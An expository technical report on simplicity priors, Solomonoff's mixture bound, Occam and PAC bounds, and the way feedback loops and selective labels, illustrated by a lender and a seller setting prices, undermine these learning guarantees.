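# When a Preference for Simple Hypotheses Is Enough to Learn, and What Changes When the Learner Shapes Its Own Data

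## Simplicity priors and three ways of getting data

Among competing explanations, a simplicity prior gives more initial credibility to those with shorter descriptions. It is a quantitative version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts. Ray Solomonoff published a general theory of prediction based on this idea in 1964, and later writers proved that a learner of his kind predicts well when its data meet certain conditions. One of these conditions, which is easy to overlook, is that the learner's actions must not affect the data. Models now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical test, and each decision also determines what the model's owner finds out afterwards.

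### Hypotheses, priors and Bayes' rule

In this literature, a hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives two examples. The hypothesis that a coin is fair assigns heads a probability of one half on each toss, whatever came before. The hypothesis that a deck of cards is in a specific order assigns probability one to a particular next card and zero to all the others.

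Before any data arrive, the learner gives each hypothesis a weight, and the weights sum to one. These starting weights are the prior. Bayes' rule fixes how they change: multiply each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescale so that the weights sum to one again. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / Σ P(D | H′) · P(H′),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis H′ that the learner considers. To predict, the learner need not choose a winner. It can average the predictions of all the hypotheses, counting each by its current weight.

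Take five observations: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. A short rule fits them: the number in position n, counting from zero, is 2n. So does a longer one:

2n + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4).

The product at the end equals zero for every n from 0 to 4, so the two rules agree on all five observations. At n = 5, the short rule gives 10 and the long one gives 130. Multiplying the product by a suitable constant would give any other sixth number. *FACT* (2022), a paper on learning the rules behind integer sequences, makes the same point about these five numbers, noting that every continuation fits some polynomial. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives a similar example in which 2, 4, 6, 8 continues as 10 or as 58, and notes that intelligence tests accept only the simple answer.

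Both rules gave probability one to the five observations, so updating by Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. Any preference for 10 over 130 therefore comes from the prior. Such a preference is an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some predictions over others when the data so far fit both equally well.

A learner needs some such bias. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible data sets, no learning algorithm performs better than any other. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that this average treats random data as no less likely than structured data, whereas the world is full of structure. Their answer is reasonable, but it relies on past experience of structure to justify expecting more, a step David Hume questioned in the eighteenth century. It also doesn't settle which simple rule to prefer. The numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 continue with 8 if they are Fibonacci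 numbers, but *FACT* points out that a chemist might continue with 9, because the sequence also gives the number of alkanes with a given number of carbon atoms.

### Description length

The usual measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis in a chosen language. A simplicity prior typically gives a hypothesis of length L a weight proportional to 2 to the power of −L, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose the short rule above takes 10 bits and the long rule takes 30. The short rule then starts with about a million (2 to the power of 20) times the weight of the long one, and keeps that lead through all five observations. A sixth observation of 130 would rule out the short rule, which gave that number probability zero. A simplicity prior can therefore be badly wrong and still do little lasting harm, as long as the learner sees the sixth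 observation.

Code lengths and prior probabilities can be converted into each other. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, restate the standard result: if no codeword begins another, the values of 2^(−length) sum to at most one, and conversely any probability distribution yields such a code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) applies this to neural networks, where the choice of prior over the network's weights determines the description length, which in turn determines the inductive bias.

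The same currency can measure fit. Under the minimum description length principle, the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D | H),

the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data once the hypothesis is known. The second term is −log₂ P(D | H), which is small when the hypothesis made the data probable. Minimising the total therefore picks the hypothesis with the greatest weight after a Bayesian update from the prior 2 to the power of −L(H). A longer rule can win, but it has to save more bits on the data than it costs to write.

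The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001. One line of code can print it, while a sequence of fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data. This constant matters little for long sequences, but with only five observations it may exceed everything the data contribute. Grünwald gives this dependence on the language as one of two reasons why the ideal version of the method is not usable in practice. The other is that no program can find the shortest description of every data set.

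*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a forum post, derives a similar preference for simplicity without starting from shortest descriptions. It considers a universal computer running random bits as its program, and weights each hypothesis by how often it is produced. Short programs turn up exponentially more often than long ones, but a hypothesis can also gain weight by having many long programs. This notion of simplicity is closely related to the one based on shortest descriptions, but the two do not always agree.

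### Fitting past data and predicting new data

A good fit to past data is easy to get. For any n points with different horizontal positions, there is a polynomial of degree n − 1 or lower that passes through all of them. If the points contain random error, the polynomial fits the error too, and Grünwald notes that it typically misses a second set of points from the same source by a wide margin. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the penalty L(H) is meant to prevent it.

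Much depends on what "from the same source" means. The most common way to make the phrase precise is to assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case comes from the same probability distribution and no case affects the chances of another. Tosses of one coin meet this assumption, but cards dealt from an ordered deck do not, because each card depends on those before it. When the assumption holds for both past and future cases, the past cases are a random sample from the distribution that future cases will come from, so the learner's record on them is evidence about its future errors.

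A common source of data also reduces the effect of a poorly chosen prior. Rathmanner and Hutter write that initial beliefs get "washed out" over a long enough period, and that two people who start from different beliefs should eventually converge if their observations come from the same source. How they collect their observations determines whether the source is the same.

### Passive data, chosen labels and feedback loops

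Data are passive when the learner's choices and outputs have no effect on them. In the traditional protocol of machine learning, as *Activized Learning* (2011) describes it, an expert labels examples sampled independently at random, and the learner has to learn from the examples it is given. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. But passive data need not be i.i.d. The ordered deck is also passive, because the next card is the same whatever the learner predicts.

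The learner can instead choose which cases to have labelled. This is active learning, and its main purpose is to reduce the cost of labelling. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, cites ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million images that took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years to label. A learner that asks only for informative labels may need far fewer. In the number sequence, for example, looking again at positions 0 to 4 cannot separate the short rule from the long one, but a single request for position 5 decides between them. Because each request depends on earlier answers, the labelled cases are no longer a random sample. But in the standard setup, a request does not change the answer, and the learner can still ask about a case it has passed over.

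In a feedback loop, the learner affects its data as a side effect of how people use its outputs. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops into five types, according to which part of the decision process the decision affects. Two types matter most here. In one, the decision controls which outcomes get recorded. For example, an employer learns how well people work only from those it hires. In the other, the decision changes the outcome itself. A bank may charge a higher interest rate to a borrower it judges risky, which makes default more likely. Pagan and colleagues point out that a changed outcome creates a feedback loop only if someone uses it again, for instance to retrain the model.

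This report uses "active data collection" for both feedback loops and cases where the learner chooses which labels to request, because in both the learner affects the data it later receives. This is broader than the usual meaning of "active learning", but *Active Learning with Statistical Models* also uses a broad definition, which includes both actions and queries that influence the training set.

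### The lender

A lender will serve as the recurring example of a feedback loop. Its applicants come from a population that stays the same. For each applicant, the lender sees features x, such as income and credit history, and uses a model to estimate the probability that this person would repay. It grants the loan if the estimate reaches a threshold and refuses it otherwise. If it grants the loan, it later records the outcome y, repayment or default. If it refuses, there is no outcome to record. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. From time to time, the lender retrains the model on the outcomes it has recorded.

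Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, write down what such records contain. Leaving aside the sensitive attribute, such as sex, that they track separately, and writing a(x) for the probability that the lender accepts an applicant with features x, the recorded cases follow a distribution proportional to

P(y | x) · a(x) · P(x).

The lender's selection does not change the factor P(y | x), the true chance of each outcome for such applicants, so the records fairly represent who repays among accepted applicants. Where a(x) is zero, there are no records. If the lender never changed its rule, its records could even be i.i.d., but they would be a sample of accepted applicants, not of everyone who applies.

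The data the lender observes, given its decisions, is on-path, while the repayments it would have observed from the people it refused are off-path. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that a model can only extrapolate to a group without labels, and that the extrapolation may be wrong.

Suppose that a few early borrowers without a credit history all defaulted, and that none of them had a record of paying rent on time. As in the number sequence example, two rules fit the data. The shorter rule is that people without a credit history default, and the longer one makes an exception for those who have paid their rent on time. A simplicity prior favours the shorter rule, and a lender that acts on it refuses everyone without a credit history, including the punctual tenants whose repayments would have shown that the rule was wrong. Passive data would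 eventually have included such tenants, but here the lender's own policy keeps them out of the records.

The short rule may be right, but Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, stress that a lender in this position cannot tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. In one of their simulations, the starting data contained no good outcomes from a group that made up 15% of the population, and the model refused the whole group in every round, despite retraining. They scored the model on how well it ranked good cases above bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judged only on the lender's records, it would have looked better than a model that had started from representative data, because it scored 0.811 on its own training data, slightly above the other model's 0.795. On an unbiased sample of the population, however, it scored 0.660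 and the other model scored 0.756.

The lender could get the missing information by granting some loans it would normally refuse based on its model's predictions. This is like requesting a label, except that the lender risks a default. Chien and colleagues note that borrowers approved at random may also be harmed, for example through damaged credit. The lender might also change outcomes by varying its interest rates, but the basic example holds rates fixed so that the gap in the records is the only departure from passive data.

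That gap alone can cause errors. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining just once on accepted applicants alone can produce a model as far from the one trained on complete records as the set of permitted models allows. Their proof uses a population that does not react to the model. Differences between priors may also persist, because two lenders who start with different beliefs accept different people and so may never see the same evidence.

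Guarantees proved for passive data may not hold when the learner chooses its labels or when its outputs feed back into its data. To see which hold in each case, we need to check whether each guarantee concerns only the data the learner receives or also the data it would have received had it acted differently.

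## Guarantees for data from a fixed source, from 1964

Most guarantees for simplicity priors go back to two results. The first limits the total prediction loss of the mixture of hypotheses that Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The second, the Occam bound of 1987, limits the future error of a short rule that fits its training examples. Each proof is only a few lines long and shows what the result assumes about the data.

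### The mixture bound

Solomonoff's setting is sequence prediction. Symbols arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor gives a probability to every symbol that could come next. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the modern version for sequences of 0s and 1s. Predictions are usually scored by log loss, which is −log₂ p bits when the predictor gave probability p to the symbol that arrived. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and zero for a probability of 1. Because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply, the losses over a whole sequence x add up to −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

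Now take a list of predictors p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, with positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that sum to at most one. Their mixture gives the sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + w₃p₃(x) + …

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term: ξ(x) ≥ wᵢpᵢ(x). Taking −log₂ of both sides turns this into a statement about losses:

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + log₂(1/wᵢ).

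A predictor with weight 2⁻²⁰ can therefore beat the mixture by at most 20 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

If the two rules for 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 are the only hypotheses, the long rule starts with a weight of about 2 to the power of −20. When the sixth number turns out to be 130, the mixture loses about 20 bits at once. This rules out the short rule, so the mixture predicts every later number without further loss. On a binary sequence, the loss may be spread over several symbols, but the mixture loses at least 1 bit whenever it gives the actual symbol a probability of one half or less. So if a hypothesis with weight 2 to the power of −20 predicts every symbol correctly and with certainty, the mixture can give the actual symbol a probability of one half or less at most 20 times.

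Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a computer program can express. There are infinitely many programs, but they can be listed, so each can have a positive weight while the total stays below one. The mixture then comes within a constant of every computable predictor. If the data come from one of the hypotheses, the mixture's predictions also converge with probability one to those of that hypothesis.

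The loss bound holds for every sequence, but a guarantee that holds "with probability one" allows exceptions. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends work by Hutter and Muchnik, who found a sequence that passes strict tests of randomness for fair coin tosses but on which Solomonoff's predictor never settles on a probability of one half. Such sequences together have probability zero, so they matter little in practice.

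### What the mixture bound compares

The proof of the loss bound assumes nothing about where the sequence came from. The symbols could be i.i.d., the source could drift, or an opponent could look at each prediction before choosing the next symbol. The bound therefore holds in a feedback loop. It also holds if the predictors use side information, such as the features of a loan applicant.

Suppose the lender from the running example predicts repayment with a mixture, and after the early defaults it refuses everyone without a credit history. From then on, the short rule and the longer rule, which makes an exception for punctual tenants, agree about every applicant whose outcome the lender records, so their relative weights in the mixture stay the same. The mixture's loss remains as close to the longer rule's loss as the bound requires, but the lender keeps refusing good customers.

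If the lender had used the longer rule from the start, it would have accepted the tenants and recorded different outcomes. The bound does not cover those outcomes, because it compares predictors only on the sequence that occurred. This limit matters for any learner that acts on its predictions, including Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which combines Solomonoff's mixture with a rule for choosing actions.

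### The Occam bound

Users often want to know what fraction of new cases a finished rule will get wrong, rather than the total loss on past data. The answer depends on where the old and new cases come from.

In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer and colleagues connected short rules with Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning. Under that definition, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a rule whose error is at most ε, whatever the distribution of the examples. Researchers call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

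The bound holds when the m training examples come independently from one distribution and their labels contain no noise. A rule's error is its chance of mislabelling a new example from the same distribution. The proof has three steps.

1. Take one rule whose error is greater than ε. The chance that it gets a single example right is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets all m right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
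2. There are at most 2^L rules of L bits. The chance that at least one bad rule among them fits all m examples is therefore at most 2^L · e^(−εm).
3. Set this chance equal to δ and solve for ε.

The result is

ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Suppose a rule of 100 bits fits 10,000 examples, and the user accepts a 1% risk that the guarantee fails. Then L ln 2 is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and dividing their sum by 10,000 gives a bound of about 0.74%. Lengthening the rule raises the bound much more than demanding extra confidence does. Reducing the risk of failure to one in a million only raises the bound to 0.83%, while a rule of 1,000 bits would have a bound of about 7%.

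The learner may choose its rule after seeing the data, because step 2 covers all L-bit rules at once. If no codeword is a prefix of another, the same formula holds simultaneously for rules of every length. This follows from giving each L-bit rule a share of δ proportional to 2^(−L).

Finding the shortest rule that fits can take an impractical amount of computation, so Blumer and colleagues accepted a nearly shortest one. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) explains that the rule's length, L, may grow with the number of examples, m, as long as it grows more slowly than m. The ratio L/m then still tends to zero, and so does the bound.

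### Noisy labels, infinite classes and averages of rules

Real labels contain errors, and a short rule rarely fits them perfectly. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, use a version of the Occam bound that allows for this. Write P(c) for the prior weight of a rule c. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

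true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

With the same 100 bits, 10,000 examples and 1% risk, the true error exceeds the training error by at most 6.1 percentage points. This margin is wider than 0.74% because it shrinks as 1/√m rather than 1/m.

The minimum description length principle handles errors differently, by counting the bits needed to correct them. If a 100-bit rule mislabels 200 of 10,000 examples, identifying those examples takes about 1,410 more bits, for a total of about 1,510. A 500-bit rule with only 100 errors is preferable under this principle because identifying its errors takes about 800 more bits, for a lower total of about 1,300.

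Some rules have no finite length in bits, such as a straight line with real-valued coefficients that separates good loans from bad. For these, statisticians replace description length with a property of the whole class of rules, its VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* gives a standard result for a class of dimension d: a rule from the class that fits all its training examples has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once their number reaches

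(4/ε) · (d log(12/ε) + log(2/δ)).

Here d plays the same role as L in the bound for short rules. The number of parameters could not replace d. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the class of sine curves whose only parameter is frequency has an infinite VC dimension.

Vladimir Vapnik's method of structural risk minimisation arranges classes of rules in a series and selects the rule with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of its class. It chooses a rule from a richer class only if that rule reduces training error by more than the added penalty.

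PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a learner that draws its rule at random from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. They replace ln(1/P(c)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior P, which measures how far the learner has moved from its starting weights. If Q puts all its weight on one rule c, this divergence equals ln(1/P(c)), and the bound is close to the Occam bound. If many rules with a fair share of the prior weight all do well, Q can spread over them, which shrinks the margin.

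### No free lunch

The Occam bound holds for every distribution of examples, and it is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all possible data sets. The bound applies only when a short rule fits the data, and in the no-free-lunch average this almost never happens. There are 2^10,000 ways to label 10,000 examples with 0s and 1s, and the rules of 100 bits can produce at most 2^100 of them. If all labellings are equally likely, the chance that any such rule fits is therefore at most 2^(−9,900).

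Whether some short rule fits depends on the problem, and no theorem can guarantee it. Sterkenburg concludes that users should study the assumptions behind their methods rather than look for a universal method. The bounds are still useful to someone who doubts that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the bounds do not assume that simple rules are more likely to be accurate. The bounds keep training error close to true error, so if the learner's rules are too simple for the problem, the learner will probably see a high training error.

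### The choice of language

Description lengths in two languages can differ by at most a constant, which is roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. This result, the invariance theorem, only partly removes the dependence on language. Sterkenburg points out that the difference per symbol disappears as the sequence grows if the two languages are fixed first, but that for any fixed sequence one can find two languages that make the difference as large as one likes. The theorem also does not ensure that two versions of Solomonoff's predictor converge to the same predictions on every sequence.

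If the 100-bit rule takes 200 more bits to describe in another language, its error bound rises from 0.74% to about 2.1%. Both bounds are valid if the user chose the language before seeing the data. A user who chose it afterwards could pick a language that encodes the selected rule in one bit, and the proof would no longer apply.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard dependence on the language as unavoidable, because what a learner can learn efficiently also depends on how it writes its hypotheses. They cite certain logical formulas that no known efficient method can learn in their original format, but that can be learned efficiently if the learner may write its answer in a different format. This is a good reason to choose a language carefully, but it does not show which language is right.

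### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam raised a different problem in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a general logic of induction. Given any predictor that a computer can run, a program can compute its prediction at each step and output a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. Some other computable predictor forecasts the resulting sequence perfectly, while the original loses at least 1 bit at every step. Hence no computable predictor can keep its total loss within a constant of every other computable predictor's.

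Solomonoff's mixture escapes this argument only because no program can compute it. Leonid Levin's rigorous version, from the early 1970s, widens the class to hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The mixture itself then belongs to the class, but Sterkenburg shows that still no program can compute its predictions. A program can produce estimates that eventually converge on the right prediction, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

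Defenders such as Rathmanner and Hutter treat Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg answers that, given a suitable universal machine, any computable method counts as an approximation, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction rules out very little.

A more modest loss bound still holds for a mixture over a limited pool of computable predictors. The mixture's total loss exceeds each predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that predictor's prior weight, even on the sequence that Putnam's argument constructs against the mixture. On that sequence, the mixture loses at least 1 bit per step, but every predictor in the pool does almost as badly.

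### Is simplicity doing the work?

The proof that Solomonoff's mixture converges relies on a property called dominance. For each hypothesis, the mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Any positive weights achieve this, whether or not they favour short programs. Sterkenburg adds that weighting programs by their length yields the same family of predictors as mixing Levin's hypotheses with any computable weights. He therefore finds it unclear what Occam's razor contributes to the guarantee.

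This criticism seems right about convergence in the long run. With limited data, the size of the weights matters too, because the mixture may fall behind a good hypothesis of weight w by as much as log₂(1/w). The starting weights of infinitely many hypotheses must sum to one, so all but a few must be very small. Description length is one way to decide which hypotheses start with more weight, but the theorem does not show that it is the best way.

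*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), an online note, makes a similar point about the Occam bound. Step 2 of the proof depends on the number of rules, and short rules help only because there are few of them. The note numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number has the form k^(k^k), where k is a prime no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules have enormous numbers and must be very long programs. But with 10,000 examples there are only about 1,200 of them, so if one fits all the examples, its error is at most about 0.12%, again with a 1% risk of failure. This is a better guarantee than the one for the 100-bit rule.

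In a 2020 paper, Daniel Herrmann went further and described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that searches only the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there are no most complex hypotheses when descriptions can be arbitrarily long. More importantly, they argue that a small class helps only if it contains a rule that fits. A user has no reason to expect such a rule among those numbered k^(k^k) without already knowing something unusual about the problem. If rules are ordered by length, the learner can start with the shortest and continue until one fits.

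This reply explains why an ordering by length is practical, but it gives no reason to think that short rules are more often true. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this and quote Judea Pearl's 1978 remark that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

### Misspecification with independent data

Some methods that use a simplicity prior can fail even with plentiful, independent data from a fixed source. Grünwald and Langford proved that when no available hypothesis is true, which statisticians call misspecification, Bayes' rule and the minimum description length principle can both keep producing poor classifiers no matter how much data is available.

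In their setting, a hypothesis combines a classifier with a single error rate for all examples. A lender would use such a hypothesis if it assumed that unexpected defaults are equally likely among all applicants. Grünwald and Langford then construct a problem in which errors are not spread evenly. In one instance, a good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples, and each classifier in an infinite list of bad ones is wrong on 35%. The bad classifiers are always right on easy examples, which make up 30% of the total. On the remaining 70%, the hard examples, each bad classifier is right half the time, independently of the others.

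With 1,000 examples, about 700 are hard, so any given bad classifier has about a 2^(−700) chance of getting all the hard ones right. One of the first 2^700 or so classifiers on the list probably fits all the data by luck, and naming it takes about 700 bits. Naming the good classifier takes few bits, but listing its errors takes about 722. The description length method therefore picks the lucky classifier, which will be wrong on 35% of new examples. More data does not help, since both totals grow in proportion to the number of examples.

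When the best available error is 20%, the description length method's error can be up to 16 percentage points higher. For full Bayesian averaging, Grünwald and Langford proved a gap of up to 5.9 points and suspected that the true limit is as large as for description length. The failure can occur even if the good classifier starts with nearly all the prior weight, as long as the weights of the others fall slowly enough along the list.

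This is consistent with the mixture bound, which limits log loss in bits, not the number of errors. A predictor that is certain about the easy examples and undecided about the hard ones makes more errors than the good classifier but has a lower log loss. It loses 0.7 bits per example on average, while the good classifier, with its constant error rate of 20%, loses 0.722.

Grünwald and Langford fix this by choosing the classifier with the smallest Occam bound for noisy labels. In the example, the lucky classifier has a training error of zero, but its 700 bits add a margin of about 0.49. The good classifier has a training error of about 0.20 and a margin that shrinks towards zero, so with enough data it has the smaller bound and is chosen. They prove that this method approaches the best available error for any distribution and any prior that gives every classifier some weight.

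Another fix keeps Bayes' rule but raises each likelihood to a power η between zero and one, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior. With η = 0.9, the good classifier's 722 bits fall to about 650, which is less than the 700 bits needed to specify its rival.

The construction requires a class of infinite VC dimension. With a finite list of n classifiers, Bayes' rule eventually recovers, although it can still do worse than the repaired method with fewer than log n examples. Grünwald and Langford also concede that their way of turning classifiers into probabilities is more common for classifiers with numerical outputs than for the yes-or-no classifiers they study.

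### Three conditions

The guarantees depend on three conditions: a fixed source, prior weight and coverage. The rest of this report uses these conditions to compare cases.

A fixed source supplies passive data and stays the same over time. The Occam bound also requires independent examples, because step 1 multiplies the chances of m separate successes. The convergence theorem for the mixture allows dependent data, such as cards from an ordered deck, as long as one of the hypotheses describes the source. The mixture's loss bound doesn't require a fixed source, but it covers only the sequence that occurred.

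The prior weight condition requires a good hypothesis to have non-negligible prior weight. A weight of 2^(−L) adds at most L bits to the mixture's loss, and it adds L ln 2 / m to the error bound for a rule that fits perfectly. Convergence requires a good hypothesis that is true. If none is true, one with a low error rate can be enough, but only for a method that handles misspecification.

Coverage means that the data include the kinds of case on which the learner will be judged. The i.i.d. assumption provides this if it holds for future cases too. The lender lacks coverage because its records come only from applicants it accepted. Suppose it accepts 60% of applicants under an unchanging policy, and a 100-bit rule fits 10,000 of its records. With 99% confidence, the rule is wrong about at most 0.74% of the applicants whom that policy would accept. The bound does not apply to the other 40%,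 and if the rule were wrong about all of them, its error over all applicants could reach 40.4%. Ten times as many records from accepted applicants would reduce the 0.74% to 0.074%, but the rule could still be wrong about everyone the lender refuses.

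## Learners that stop experimenting, from 1974

Economists encountered the lender's problem in the 1970s when they studied how a seller should find the best price, and control theorists encountered it when they studied how to adjust a system while still estimating how it responds. In both fields, a learner could process its data without error and still settle permanently on the wrong answer.

### Rothschild's pricing problem

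Rothschild's (1974) *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* studied a seller who does not know how likely customers are to buy at each price. The seller chooses from a finite set of prices and sees only the sales at the chosen price. Researchers call such problems bandits because a gambler faces the same problem when choosing between two arms of a slot machine with unknown average payouts.

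A greedy seller always charges the price that looks best so far. If the better price does badly in its first few trials by chance, this seller drops it and never collects the sales data that could correct the bad record. Rothschild studied a seller who instead updates a prior by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted profit over an infinite future. This seller will sacrifice some profit today to learn about demand. Rothschild proved that even this seller can, with positive probability, end up charging the worse price for ever.

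Suppose the seller knows the profit from price A well but is unsure about price B. Trying B again has an expected cost now and a possible benefit later, if B turns out to be better. After enough bad luck with B, the expected benefit falls below the cost, so the seller returns to A. The seller learns nothing about B from sales at A, so it has no reason to try B again in any later period. Stopping was right given what the seller knew, but B may still be the better price. Researchers call this incomplete learning.

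### The lender's calculation

A similar calculation applies to the lender, once its two rules give probabilities rather than certainties. The short rule predicts that applicants without a credit history repay half the time. The longer rule makes the same prediction, except that those with steady rent payments repay 90% of the time. The short rule has a weight of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. Under a simplicity prior, these four-to-one odds mean that the longer rule is only two bits longer.

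Suppose that the lender gains $30 when a borrower repays and loses $70 on a default, so that it breaks even at a repayment rate of 70%. For an applicant with steady rent payments, the expected rate is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

A greedy lender therefore refuses all such applicants. The two rules agree about everyone else, so the expected rate stays at 58% no matter how many other loans the lender makes.

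Twenty trial loans could settle the matter. If the longer rule is true, about 18 of the 20 borrowers will repay. Each repayment multiplies the odds in favour of the longer rule by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each default multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Starting from odds of 0.25, 18 repayments and 2 defaults give

0.25 × 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 393,

or about 393 to 1 for the longer rule. The lender would then expect almost 90% of these applicants to repay and would accept them all.

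The prior in this example is not extreme. On passive data, a starting weight of 0.2 could add at most 2.3 bits to the mixture's total log loss. Here it makes the lender lose every good customer in the group, because the lender's choices keep the prior from being tested.

### Patience

The trial is worth its cost only if the lender cares enough about later applicants. A loan at an expected repayment rate of 58% loses $12 on average, so a trial of twenty loans costs $240. Suppose the lender then accepts the group permanently if at least 16 borrowers repaid, the point at which the longer rule overtakes the short one. Allowing for the small chance of a misleading result, this plan earns an average of about $3.73 on each later applicant of this kind. Without discounting, the lender recovers the $240 after about 64 such applicants.

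Suppose the lender values a dollar from the next such applicant at δ dollars today, where δ is less than one. The twenty-loan trial is worthwhile only if δ exceeds about 0.987. A trial that the lender could stop after early defaults would be worthwhile at a lower δ. But even if the lender could learn the truth from a single loan, that loan would cost $12. It would bring in an average of $4 on each later applicant, because the longer rule has a one-in-five chance of being true and would then earn $20 a loan. Those later gains are worth 4δ/(1 − δ) dollars today, which equals $12 at δ = 0.75. Below that value, no trial is worthwhile, and the lender's best policy is to refuse the whole group forever.

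A patient lender can also stop too soon. At δ = 0.99, a trial is worth starting, but three defaults in a row would lower the weight of the longer rule to about 0.2%, and no further loan would then be worth its expected cost. If the longer rule is true, the first three loans all default one time in a thousand. More patience makes the mistake rarer, but with any discounting, some run of bad luck would still end the trial.

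Because δ applies per applicant rather than per year, it depends on how often such people apply. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a lender that sees one such applicant a month has a δ of about 0.996, and one that sees one a year has a δ of about 0.95. Only the first lender would find the twenty-loan trial worthwhile. A lender therefore has less reason to learn about a small group than a large one.

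When a large lender with many applicants never experiments, the more likely reason is that its method ignores the value of information altogether. Impatience alone is an unlikely explanation. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes a common commercial practice in which a company estimates demand and then charges the best price for those estimates, as if it would never repeat the exercise.

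### Beliefs that settle in the wrong place

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended this line of work to a broad class of decisions. They proved that under general conditions the learner's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. The best policy leads to complete learning in some problems but not in others.

A Bayesian learner's beliefs converge because it cannot expect its weights to rise or fall on average. Before a trial loan, the lender gives the longer rule a weight of 0.2 and expects repayment with probability 0.58. Repayment would raise the weight to 0.31, and default would lower it to 0.048. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.2. A quantity that stays between zero and one and whose expected change is always zero converges with probability one. This argument does not show that the weight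 converges to the correct value, and a weight that never changes also counts as converged.

A learner can also stop learning while still receiving data that look informative. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At price p, the chance of a sale is 1.4 − 0.9p under the first and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. But at a price of 1, both curves give a 50% chance of a sale, so the seller can't learn which curve is right from whether customers buy.

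A greedy seller who gives the second curve a weight of two thirds will choose exactly this price. The weighted average of the two curves is a sale probability of 1 − 0.5p, and the expected revenue p(1 − 0.5p) is highest at p = 1. The seller's belief then never changes, however many customers come. Harrison and colleagues show that a greedy seller who starts with a different belief may also converge to the uninformative price. McLennan showed in 1984 that the same thing can happen to an optimal seller who discounts future profits.

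Avoiding such prices solves the problem in this two-curve model. Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's beliefs approach the truth exponentially fast if the policy always picks prices at which the two curves' predicted chances of a sale differ by at least a fixed amount. They also give two modified greedy policies whose total expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the right curve, stays below a constant however many customers arrive.

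### Repeated least squares

Control theorists studied learners that use a single best estimate instead of a full set of weights. An engineer wants to keep a reading y close to a target by adjusting a setting x, but does not know how strongly y responds to x. A natural method is to fit a line to past data by least squares, choose the setting that would be best if the fit were right, record the result and repeat. Simulations by Anderson and Taylor in 1976 suggested that the estimates would converge to the truth. *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) gives a counterexample in which the settings converge to the edge of the permitted range instead of the correct value.

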